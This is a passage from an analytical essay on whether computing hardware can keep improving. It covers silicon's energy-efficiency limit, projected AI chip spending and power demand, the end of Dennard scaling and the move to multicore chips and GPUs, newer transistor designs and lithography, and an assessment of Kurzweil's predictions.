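The midpoints of the ranges (on a logarithmic scale) give about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation for the switches and 6 × 10^-17 for the wires, or 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. The team instead drew values at random from the ranges many times, allowed for some correlation between them, and averaged the results to get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. This estimate is lower because a single unfavorable value is enough to make an operation use much more energy. Even this ideal chip would use about 74,000 times the Landauer limit per operation.

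The estimate has a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction. If every wire value were at its worst, the limit would be only 1.5 × 10^13 operations per joule, compared with the 1.1 × 10^13 that Blackwell Ultra already achieves. That extreme is very unlikely under the estimate, but it shows how much the limit depends on the wires, which have improved far less than the transistors.

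How much more efficient chips can become depends on the starting point. Ho and colleagues compared their limit with the H100, NVIDIA's 2022 accelerator, which performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number's length in bits, so a 16-bit operation should use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. By this estimate, efficiency could improve 207-fold. The estimate rises to about 440-fold if it starts from Blackwell Ultra's actual 4-bit speed, because real chips gain less from shorter numbers than the square rule predicts.

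At the rate in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a 207-fold gain from 2022 would take ln 207 / ln 1.4 = 16 years, until 2038. A 440-fold gain from 2025 would take 18 years, until 2043. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower rate of 34% a year for whole systems, which moves the second date to 2046. If the limit is off by a factor of five, any of these dates would move by about five years.

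Progress will probably slow gradually before then, following an S-curve like Kurzweil's, rather than continue at 40% a year and suddenly stop. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues consulted projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, while their most optimistic case assumes 2.5 nanometres.

The limit also applies only to one kind of machine. Ho and colleagues assumed digital circuits that store information as electric charge, lose the energy of each switch as heat, keep memory separate from logic and contain no engineered nanomaterials. Optical, analogue or reversible machines, or circuits of Kurzweil's nanotubes, would break at least one of these assumptions. The estimate therefore describes how far the present device paradigm can go, but it is little guide to the limits of computing as a whole.

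### Factories and research effort

Making smaller transistors has also become steadily more expensive. Rock's law, a rule of thumb, is that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, said in 2024 that three factories planned for Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. The cost per transistor can still fall if each factory's output of transistors grows faster than its cost, but fewer companies can afford to compete. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest features, and three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

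Even so, a factory costs little compared with what the customers spend. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) at $777 billion in 2026, and one leading factory costs less than 3% of that. In the short run, the constraint is how quickly suppliers can expand. Epoch AI thinks fast memory was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025, when AI demand also raised prices for the makers of phones, cars and game consoles.

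Research has become harder too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity as the growth rate of transistor density divided by the number of researchers that chip companies' research budgets could have hired. Density had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but by 2014 sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity had fallen by almost 7% a year. They found the same pattern in other industries. *Are We Waiting for the Next Computational Paradigm?* cites this work as evidence that computing is maturing within its present paradigm.

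The finding depends on measuring progress in percentages, as Moore's law does. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971, because a doubling adds billions to a chip instead of a few thousand. But the data suggest that each doubling takes more effort than the last, contrary to the constant returns in Kurzweil's model. If the trend continued, keeping up the old pace until 2043 would take roughly three times as many researchers as in 2026. That would be expensive, but chip companies can afford it while their sales grow as fast as they do now.

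### How fast spending has to rise

Most of the recent growth in AI computing has come from buying more chips rather than better ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Computing power per dollar is growing by a factor of only 1.49 a year. Spending on chips must therefore be growing by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68 a year, doubling every 16 months.

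AI chip sales have followed this path so far. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, an increase of 63%. World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, so AI chip sales equaled about 0.17% of it. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, January 2026* (2026) projects world economic growth of a little over 3% a year. If both trends continue, with sales growing by 68% a year and world output by 3.2%, sales as a share of output will grow by about 63% a year, reaching 0.17% × (1.68 / 1.032)^t after t years.

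Chips are only part of the cost, because their owners also need buildings, networks and power equipment. Hyperscalers' capital spending includes these, but also warehouses and other investments unrelated to AI. The table applies the same growth rate to both measures and gives the first full year above each threshold.

| What is counted | Starting point | Above 1% of world output | Above 5% of world output |
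|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips only | $196 billion in 2025 | 2029 | 2032 |
| All hyperscaler capital spending | $777 billion in 2026 | 2027 | 2031 |

Five percent of world output is about twice what the world's governments spend on their armed forces. The dates are not very sensitive to the inputs. If price-performance grows by 36% to 66% a year, the range Epoch AI gives, chip spending would pass 5% of world output between 2031 and 2034. Google's TPU v6e gives Google about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, mainly because Google pays manufacturing cost plus a supplier's margin instead of NVIDIA's selling price. If every buyer could get chips on those terms, each date would be about two years later.

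A single training run faces a tighter constraint. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the computing power of newly sold chips. The largest run's share of the world's new computing power therefore roughly doubles each year. The share is still small, but it cannot keep doubling indefinitely.

### Electricity, data centres and finance in 2026

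Price-performance and energy efficiency have improved at about the same rate, so the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly constant and electricity use rises with spending. An H100 costs about $30,000 and draws 700 watts. Chips account for about 40% of the power used in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so $1 billion of H100s needs nearly 60 megawatts. At that ratio, the chips sold in 2032 in the first row of the table would need more than 400 gigawatts. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so one year's chips would raise its consumption by about an eighth.

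Nothing on that scale is under construction. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, projects that AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and thinks the country can probably supply it. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power. Grid connections have been slow, but xAI avoided the wait by installing gas turbines and had a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. If data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by using less power at peak times, the existing grid could serve another 76 gigawatts, though Ostrovsky concedes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

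That is a good argument for 100 gigawatts in 2030, but a much weaker one for several hundred gigawatts a year soon afterwards, when no spare capacity would remain and gas turbines would be scarce.

The hyperscalers were also running short of their own money in 2026. In July The Next Web (2026) cited Epoch AI's estimate that their capital spending was growing by about 70% a year, almost exactly the rate in the calculation above, while cash from their operations was growing by 23%. Spending was expected to exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had only $1.2 billion left after investment in the year to March, compared with about $26 billion a year earlier. The companies are turning to borrowing, new shares and large leases to make up the difference (FactSet, 2026).

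Outside finance lets spending grow faster than cash flow for some years, but only if lenders and shareholders believe in the returns. S&P Global (2026) describes a typical investment cycle in which spending continues until the return on the next project falls below the cost of financing it, and then investment drops for a period. Analysts expect five companies to account for 52% of all capital spending in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 13% in 2020. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) lists a repricing in financial markets among the main risks to the world economy.

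### When a new paradigm would be needed, and for what

Epoch AI, the most prominent source of the view that growth can continue, expects present trends in computing to last through 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that if they do, the leading system of 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, and that power would be the hardest of these to obtain. Today's largest sites draw about 1 gigawatt, and the largest American power plant can generate about 7. Ostrovsky expects developers to get around this limit by training a single model across several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable.

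Known construction plans for the largest data centres are already a little behind the recent growth trend. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so the trend implies about 6 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site Epoch AI names for that date, should have 3.7 million. The shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown, because other companies may have larger undisclosed plans and gigawatt sites take only about two years to build.

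Financial analysts expect spending growth to stall much earlier. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast that hyperscaler spending will rise to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If AI's share of that spending stayed the same, the computing power sold each year would then grow only as fast as price-performance, by about 49% a year instead of 150%. Between 2026 and 2030 it would rise about 8-fold instead of 39-fold. But analysts have repeatedly underestimated this spending. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July. The flat forecast after 2027 may reflect reluctance to extrapolate more than any specific reason to expect growth to stop.

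After 2030, much depends on AI's earnings. Ostrovsky points out that the fastest-growing AI company's revenue has risen about tenfold a year, and that AI could keep attracting investment if it speeds up the whole economy. But faster growth alone does not raise the ceiling much. If the world economy grew by 10% a year, chip spending would reach 5% of output only about a year later than if it grew by 3%. A stronger argument is that a society whose growth came mostly from AI might choose to spend far more than 5% of its output on computing.

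Getting today's AI abilities at lower cost does not require new hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given level on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, much faster than the price of computation. At the lower rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost 32 cents in five years. These savings may slow if, as Shulman argued, they depend partly on cheaper computing. A given amount of computing capacity can also run more AI agents than before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

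Sustaining the present growth in computing power is much harder. To keep spending at a constant share of world output, price-performance would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year, doubling in less than ten months instead of twenty. A new device ten times cheaper that then improved at the old rate would postpone the 5% date by less than five years, from 2032 to about 2037. Under the third of the four tests, the new paradigm would have to change the rate of growth, so a single large gain would not be enough.

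The physical limit matters more than the growth rate when the goal is fixed but distant. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price. If chips were free and reached the efficiency limit, the same work would cost about $15 in electricity, roughly 2,300 times less than the chip and its power cost now. Cotra had allowed for a millionfold fall in the price of computation from its 2020 level. Conventional silicon could approach that only if it used numbers with far fewer bits or if electricity became much cheaper.

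At the limit, a dollar of electricity buys about 10^22 16-bit operations. Cotra's short-horizon anchor, 10^32 FLOP, would cost about $10 billion in electricity, which several companies could already afford. Her medium-horizon anchor would cost about $3 trillion, or 2.5% of annual world output. The long-horizon anchor, 10^37 FLOP, would cost about eight years of world output, so reaching it would require a different kind of hardware or a method that needs far less computation.

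## From faster processors to parallel ones, 2004 to 2007

Silicon chips reached one physical limit decades before the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues calculated. Until about 2004, each generation of smaller transistors was faster and used less power. Then the supply voltage almost stopped falling, and manufacturers could no longer speed up a single processor much without overheating the chip, so they began putting several processors on each chip.

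### Dennard scaling

A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal. At one gigahertz (GHz), it takes a billion steps a second. Whenever a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance C, which takes energy proportional to C × V², where V is the supply voltage. A transistor that switches f times a second therefore uses power proportional to C × V² × f.

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what happens when a manufacturer reduces a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. A typical generation reduced them by 30%, to 0.7 of their former size:

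- Capacitance depends on the area of the transistor's control electrode, or gate, divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. It becomes 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7.
- Voltage becomes 0.7.
- The transistor can switch 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as often, because its parts are closer together.
- Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49.
- Area per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

A transistor's power use and area shrink by the same proportion, so the power per square millimetre of chip stays the same. Under this rule, called Dennard scaling, manufacturers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip of the same size, each about 40% faster, without the chip using more electricity or producing more heat.

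Real chips followed the rule only loosely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues showed in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s and then began to fall with the size of the transistors. Power per unit of area still rose about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and 2005. One reason was that designers doubled clock speeds with each generation, although faster transistors accounted for only about a 1.4-fold increase. They got the rest mainly by dividing the work on each instruction into more, shorter steps. The last major Pentium 4 design, which Intel released in 2004, used more than 30 steps. Chips were therefore already hot when the voltage stopped falling.

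### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through because random thermal motion carries some electrons over the barrier that should stop them. The leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) wrote that lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold on a hot chip. Lowering a 300-millivolt threshold by 30%, to 210, would therefore increase leakage about eightfold in one generation.

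Engineers could have lowered only the supply voltage, but transistors switch more slowly as it approaches the threshold voltage. Dennard and colleagues put the turning point at the 90-nanometre generation, which ran at 1 to 1.2 volts. Leakage was by then a significant part of total power, so lowering both voltages again would have made a chip of the same speed use more power.

Electrons were also leaking through the insulator under the gate. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), this current became significant once the insulator was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007, manufacturers reduced this leak by changing the insulating material, but this did not solve the threshold problem.

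If the voltage instead stays constant, power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 1² × 1.43 = 1, so a transistor half the size uses as much power as before and the power per unit of area doubles. Dennard and colleagues found the same rate of increase, a fourfold rise in two generations. After five generations, a chip that produced 100 watts of heat would produce 3,200.

The industry had plenty of warning. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Dennard's 1974 paper already noted the problem with the threshold. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, describes a 1995 paper that Dennard co-wrote, which discussed the same problem in guidelines for the years up to 2004. Intel still expected its 2004 Pentium 4 design to pass 5 GHz, but it never sold a Pentium 4 faster than 3.8 GHz.

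### Clock speeds and a cancelled chip

In *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004), the software developer Herb Sutter described the break as it was happening. He wrote that Intel's chips had reached 2 GHz in August 2001 and that the trend before 2003 pointed to 10 GHz by early 2005, but the fastest ran at about 3.4 GHz. Intel dropped plans for a 4 GHz chip in autumn 2004 and, according to CRN's *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors*, moved the resources to chips with two processors and other projects.

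Heat did not set an absolute maximum speed. Sutter mentions that Intel had faster sample chips running in the laboratory, but with impractical amounts of cooling. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes the obstacle as economic, because chips already used so much power that higher clock speeds were hardly worth the cost.

Intel had made its more important decision on 7 May 2004 (Semiconductor Digest, 2004), when it cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its latest Pentium 4, along with a related server chip called Jayhawk. Both were fast single processors. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a digest of a New York Times story, reports that Intel acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, told the newspaper that "classical scaling is dead".

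Intel spokesman Bill Kircos denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties had caused the cancellation. He said Intel had simply found it could release its dual-processor chips sooner, IT World Canada reported. Both explanations may be partly true, but heat is the more convincing one. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* notes that Sun Microsystems had made the same choice a month earlier, so the problem was not unique to Intel.

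*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026) charts the effect on performance, using standard test programs that work mainly with whole numbers. It is the opening chapter of *Computer Architecture* (2025), a textbook by two leading computer architects, John Hennessy and David Patterson, and their co-author Christos Kozyrakis. The doubling times below follow from the growth rates.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main causes |
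|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | Better manufacturing |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Microprocessors and better processor designs |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | End of Dennard scaling, and few instructions left to overlap |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | about 6 years | Limits on dividing work between processors |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 8 years | Slowing of Moore's law |

If performance had kept growing by 52% a year after 2003, it would have risen about 2,850-fold by 2022. It actually rose about 15-fold, and single processors improved by less than that, because since 2007 the best scores have come from software that automatically splits some of the work between several processors.

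Power was only one cause of the slowdown in 2003, and the growth of the 1990s would have been hard to sustain even with unlimited cooling. Designers had also been gaining speed by having a processor work on many instructions of one program at once. To do so, the processor has to guess which way the program will branch, and it throws away any work based on a wrong guess. One later Intel chip wasted an average of 19% of its instructions this way.

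### Several cores on one chip

A multicore chip contains several complete processors, called cores. If designers slow a core's clock by 20% and can therefore lower its voltage by 20%, the power formula gives a power of 0.8² × 0.8 = 0.51 times the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one, but do 1.6 times as much work if they share it perfectly.

Dennard and colleagues calculated that between the 65- and 32-nanometre generations, a manufacturer could fit four times as many processors on a chip and make each 32% faster while keeping total power constant. Total performance would rise 5.3-fold over those two generations, compared with 8-fold if Dennard scaling had continued. In theory, multicore chips could therefore recover most of the performance growth the industry had lost.

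But programmers had to divide their programs into parts that could run at the same time. Sutter's "free lunch" was the speed that old programs had gained from every new processor without being changed. In 2004 the vast majority of applications could use only one core. Even a program that used two cores would not run twice as fast, because the cores have to coordinate their work and sometimes wait for each other.

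Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the maximum speedup a program can get from multiple cores. If a fraction s of the program's running time is serial, meaning that its steps must happen one after another, and N cores share the rest perfectly, the program runs 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as on one core. With 10% serial work and four cores, that is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/4), or about 3.1 times as fast.

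| Serial share of the work | 4 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 times as fast | 39 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 8.8 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

If even a small part of a program must run serially, most of a large chip is wasted. When 10% of the work is serial, going from 4 cores to 64 makes the program less than three times as fast. The idle cores also use some power, although designers can switch much of it off.

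Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size. John Gustafson, a computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger tasks. A weather forecaster, for example, may use them to divide the atmosphere into smaller cells. The parallel work then grows while the serial work stays about the same, so extra processors remain useful. The objection holds for forecasting and many other scientific calculations, but not when someone wants an existing spreadsheet to open faster.

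### Graphics processors become general computers

Graphics processors (GPUs) had been parallel from the start because drawing an image suits parallel hardware unusually well. A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about two million pixels. The chip runs the same short program for each pixel, and it can usually work out one pixel's colour without knowing its neighbour's.

GPU designers could therefore leave out much of the circuitry that an ordinary processor uses to speed up a single sequence of instructions, and use the space for arithmetic. One instruction controls many arithmetic units at once, which saves energy because the chip doesn't have to fetch the instruction separately for each unit. While some calculations wait for data from memory, the chip works on others.

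Around 2001, graphics card manufacturers began to let programmers write their own programs for each pixel, and researchers soon tried these programs on problems other than graphics. In 2001, Scott Larsen and David McAllister of the University of North Carolina multiplied matrices on a graphics card. They had to store the matrices as images and have the card draw the answer, and its arithmetic was accurate to only 8 bits. Later cards could handle fractions properly. In 2004, Ian Buck and colleagues at Stanford University presented Brook, a programming language that let users write calculations without describing them as pictures.

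Buck joined NVIDIA, which announced a system called CUDA in November 2006 and released its first full version in June 2007. CUDA let people write programs for the GPU in an extended form of C, a common programming language. The GeForce 8800 GTX, the chip NVIDIA launched with CUDA, had 128 small arithmetic units that ran at 1.35 GHz, less than half the clock speed of a fast Pentium 4. It could perform at most about 346 billion FLOP per second, compared with about 47 billion for a fast Intel chip of 2006 with two cores at 2.93 GHz.

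The sevenfold advantage mattered more than it would have ten years earlier. Programmers had been reluctant to rewrite their programs for special hardware because ordinary processors would soon catch up. At 52% growth a year, an ordinary processor makes up a sevenfold gap in under five years. At 23% it takes more than nine years, and at 9% more than 22. These times assume that the special chip never improves, but GPUs kept improving. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* describes them as still advancing rapidly when other scientific computing had slowed so much that sellers were supporting new machines for five years. Laboratories had previously replaced their machines after three.

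The advantage holds only for some problems. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns produces a million results, and the chip can calculate each one separately. That is also why researchers later trained neural networks on GPUs. But when neighbouring calculations take different branches of a program, the GPU has to run the branches one after the other, leaving some of its units idle. A program that follows a long chain of decisions, such as a compiler, gains little or nothing from a GPU.

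Amdahl's law applies to GPUs too. If a GPU does 90% of a program's work, measured by running time, 100 times as fast and the rest stays on the ordinary processor, the whole program runs about 9.2 times as fast (1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100)). Early reports of hundredfold gains often compared a carefully written GPU program with an ordinary program running on a single processor core. In 2010 engineers at Intel, which had an interest in the result, tuned 14 calculations for both kinds of chip and found the GPU only 2.5 times as fast on average.

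### New software on old hardware ideas

Sutter considered the move to parallel programs as large a change as the spread of object-oriented programming, which had reorganised most software in the 1990s. The performance figures support him. At the chart's growth rates, an unchanged program would have run about 66 times as fast on the newest processor in 2003 as on the newest one in 1993, but only about 2.6 times as fast in 2022 as in 2012. In the preface to the fourth edition of *Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson wrote that chip makers had all stopped developing much faster sequential processors, which had never happened before.

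Engineers also changed what they counted as an improvement, the part of a technological paradigm that Dosi emphasised. Horowitz and colleagues observed that designers now had to aim for the most performance within a fixed power limit, because the fastest possible circuit would almost certainly use too much power. According to R&D World, Intel was planning to stop marketing its processors by clock speed.

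The argument against calling this a paradigm shift is that multicore chips relied on existing technology and ideas. The cores on a multicore chip used the same kind of transistor and ran the same programs as earlier processors. Research on parallel computers went back decades, and R&D World notes that machines with 100 or more processing elements had long been on sale, with limited success. Kurzweil had already listed parallel processing as an improvement within a paradigm.

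Sutter answered the point about age by noting that object-oriented programming also dated from the late 1960s but became dominant only in the 1990s. Transistors, too, were several years old when computer makers adopted them, so the age of an idea is weak evidence against a shift. A better objection is that the transistor did not change, but that only rules out a shift of device. For people who write software that needs a lot of computation, the organisation of hardware shifted and forced them to change their methods. Most people who write ordinary office software could carry on much as before, with slower growth in performance.

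The episode also counts against part of Kurzweil's argument. The limit on processor speed did create pressure to find a successor, and parallel processors were ready, but they continued the earlier growth in performance only for work that programmers could divide. Performance on strictly serial work has not grown at its 1990s rate for more than twenty years.

### The four tests

The move to parallel processors has a better-documented cause than most technological changes. The old method of making single processors faster had reached a limit. Growth in single-processor performance fell by more than half around 2003, and the leakage that kept voltages from falling was a result of transistor physics.

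The mechanism did change, but only partly. Multicore chips divided work between processors of a familiar kind. GPUs differed more, because one instruction could control many calculations and designers accepted a lower speed for each one.

Parallel chips at best kept total performance growing at close to the old rate, because each generation of smaller transistors left room for more cores. Suitable programs also got a single large speedup when programmers first moved them to GPUs. Under the third test, the change mostly preserved an existing trend, and only for some kinds of work.

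One fast core might have matched a chip with two cores, but not one with 16. If voltage has to rise in step with clock speed, a core's power grows with the cube of its speed. Matching two cores that split the work perfectly would therefore take 8 times the power of one core, or 4 times the power of the pair, which a determined buyer might have managed. Matching 16 would take 4,096 times the power of one core, or 256 times the power of all 16, and the voltage would destroy the transistors long before the core reached that speed. A buyer could instead have linked 16 single-processor computers, but someone would still have had to write a parallel program for them.

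## The silicon transistor and the machines proposed to replace it

Multicore chips and GPUs still use silicon transistors, and no other device has replaced them. In Kurzweil's main sense of the term, a paradigm shift requires a new switching device, so computing has not had one since 2000. Manufacturers have changed the transistor's shape twice, printed it with a different kind of light, and begun to stack chips and memory. Several groups are building machines that compute in other ways, but none is close to replacing the silicon transistor in general computing.

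### Fins and nanosheets

Until about 2011, transistors were flat. Current ran between two contacts, the source and the drain, through a channel at the surface of the silicon. The gate lay on top of the channel and had to stop this current when the transistor was off. In a very short channel, the drain's electric field helps electrons cross, especially below the surface, where the gate has the least influence. Flat transistors therefore leaked more as they shrank, even when their threshold voltage wasn't lowered.

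In 2011 Intel announced that it would manufacture fin-shaped transistors, which researchers at Berkeley had demonstrated in the late 1990s. The channel is a thin upright ridge of silicon, and the gate covers it on three sides, so no part of the channel is far from the gate. The next design, the nanosheet or gate-all-around transistor, replaces the ridge with a stack of horizontal silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. Samsung began producing these transistors in 2022. TSMC adopted them in its N2 generation, which was in volume production by the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*.

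N2 chips use 25% to 30% less power than the previous generation at the same speed, or run 10% to 15% faster at the same power. "N2" stands for 2 nanometres, but the name no longer corresponds to the size of any part of the transistor, and neighbouring gates are still more than 40 nanometres apart.

### Extreme ultraviolet light

Manufacturers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. The narrowest line they can print in one exposure is about k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines. The best older machines use light of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.28, they print lines 40 nanometres wide. To print finer lines, manufacturers had to build a single layer from several exposures, which added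 cost and chances for error.

Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a smaller NA of 0.33 and k at 0.32, it prints lines of 13 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Samsung and TSMC began using them for volume production in 2018 and 2019. The newest machines have an NA of 0.55, which reduces the line width to about 8 nanometres. The engineering was difficult, but its purpose was to let manufacturers keep shrinking the same device, which Dosi and Nelson would call normal progress.

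### Density, memory cells and cost

Transistor density has kept rising, though more slowly. The table divides the published transistor counts of four leading chips by their areas.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Area | Millions per mm² | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 217 mm² | 0.19 | – |
| 2006 | NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GTX | 681 million | 484 mm² | 1.4 | 2.1 years |
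| 2016 | NVIDIA P100 | 15.3 billion | 610 mm² | 25 | 2.4 years |
| 2022 | NVIDIA H100 | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 | 3.0 years |

The latest generation suggests a sharper slowdown. TSMC's *Transistor Structure* gives N2 a little over 1.15 times the density of the 3-nanometre generation, which came two to three years earlier. At that rate, density would double only every 10 to 15 years. The figure is for a mixed chip, half logic and the rest memory and analogue circuits. Logic alone shrinks faster, but TSMC promises only a little over 20% more logic density from A14, planned for 2028. Kressel's *The end of Moore's Law?* reports a similar expectation in the industry, that doubling will take ten years instead of two.

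Shrinking has slowed more for memory cells. The fast memory on a processor chip, SRAM, uses six transistors for each bit. TSMC's smallest cell shrank from about 0.127 square micrometres in 2011 to 0.021 in 2020, halving every three and a half years. It then stayed the same size for the 3-nanometre generation, and N2 reduces it to about 0.0175, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. That amounts to a halving time of 19 years over the period from 2020 to 2025, although Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, treats it as a partial return to traditional shrinking. Fetching numbers from outside the chip uses a lot of energy, so designers need this memory, and it takes up a growing share of expensive silicon.

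For decades, transistors also became cheaper as they shrank. Kressel gives a price of $1 for a single transistor in 1960 and under $3 for a recent chip with a billion of them, so the price per transistor halved about every two years. But he says the unit cost of making the most advanced transistors has started to rise. N2, for example, fits 15% more transistors on each wafer (the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips), so the cost per transistor falls only if a wafer costs less than 15% more to make, but Lapedus notes that nanosheets are harder and more expensive to produce than fins. Press reports have put the price of a wafer at about $20,000 for the 3-nanometre generation and $30,000 for N2. If those prices are right, a buyer pays about 30% more per transistor for N2 than for the 3-nanometre generation.

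Yet buyers still get more computation for their money and electricity every year. SemiWiki reports TSMC's estimate that computing became over 140 times more energy-efficient between the company's 28-nanometre and N2 generations. That is about 42% a year from 2011 to 2025, almost the same as Epoch AI's rate for AI chips. Designers can improve a chip by using its transistors differently, even when transistors don't get cheaper.

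### Kurzweil's sixth paradigm

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over by 2019. In a talk in about 2002, he said the move to three dimensions was 10 to 15 years away, or between 2012 and 2017.

He was right about data storage, and roughly right about the timing. Flash memory, which holds the data in phones and solid-state drives, had become hard to shrink further, and in 2013 Samsung began selling flash chips with 24 layers of cells. SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper* describes current and planned designs with 276 to 332 layers. The 332-layer design stores 29 gigabits per square millimetre, or about 0.09 per layer. The last flat flash chips stored roughly 1 gigabit per square millimetre, so manufacturers went back to larger cells and got all of the improvement in density from stacking them.

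Stacking also reached the main memory of AI chips. High-bandwidth memory, which first appeared in graphics cards in 2015, is a stack of up to 16 memory chips with wires running vertically through them. In 2022 AMD began selling processors with an extra memory chip bonded on top. TSMC's version of this technology for stacking finished chips is SoIC, according to Lammers.

Logic circuits, which do the computing, have remained essentially flat. A nanosheet transistor stacks several sheets, but they form one switch, and manufacturers still place the switches side by side. Heat is a major obstacle to stacking them. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra produces up to 1,400 watts from about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, or about 0.9 watts per square millimetre. Ten such layers would have to shed about 9 watts through each square millimetre of the same surface. Flash memory avoids this problem because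 very few of its cells are active at any moment.

Heat also undermines Kurzweil's favourite example, a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry a million times more powerful than a brain. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, so the cube would perform 2 × 10^22. If each calculation used the energy of a 4-bit operation at Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional silicon, the cube would draw about 4 million watts. If each used only the Landauer limit for erasing a single bit, it would draw about 60 watts. The cube is therefore plausible only with devices thousands of times more efficient than conventional silicon could ever be.

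Nanotubes have not replaced silicon either. Kurzweil (2007) said that a nanotube circuit was due on the market the following year. In 2019, researchers at MIT built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, but Nvidia's H100, a silicon chip, has over five million times as many transistors.

So his forecast was correct for storage, partly correct for memory and wrong for computation. He also predicted the end of Moore's law, in its broad sense, too early, because density almost quadrupled between 2016 and 2022. His forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain in about 2023 was further off. $1,000 spent on H100s bought about 3 × 10^13 16-bit operations a second, 600 times fewer than the forecast required. Cheaper consumer graphics cards narrowed that gap but did not close it.

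### What quantum computers speed up

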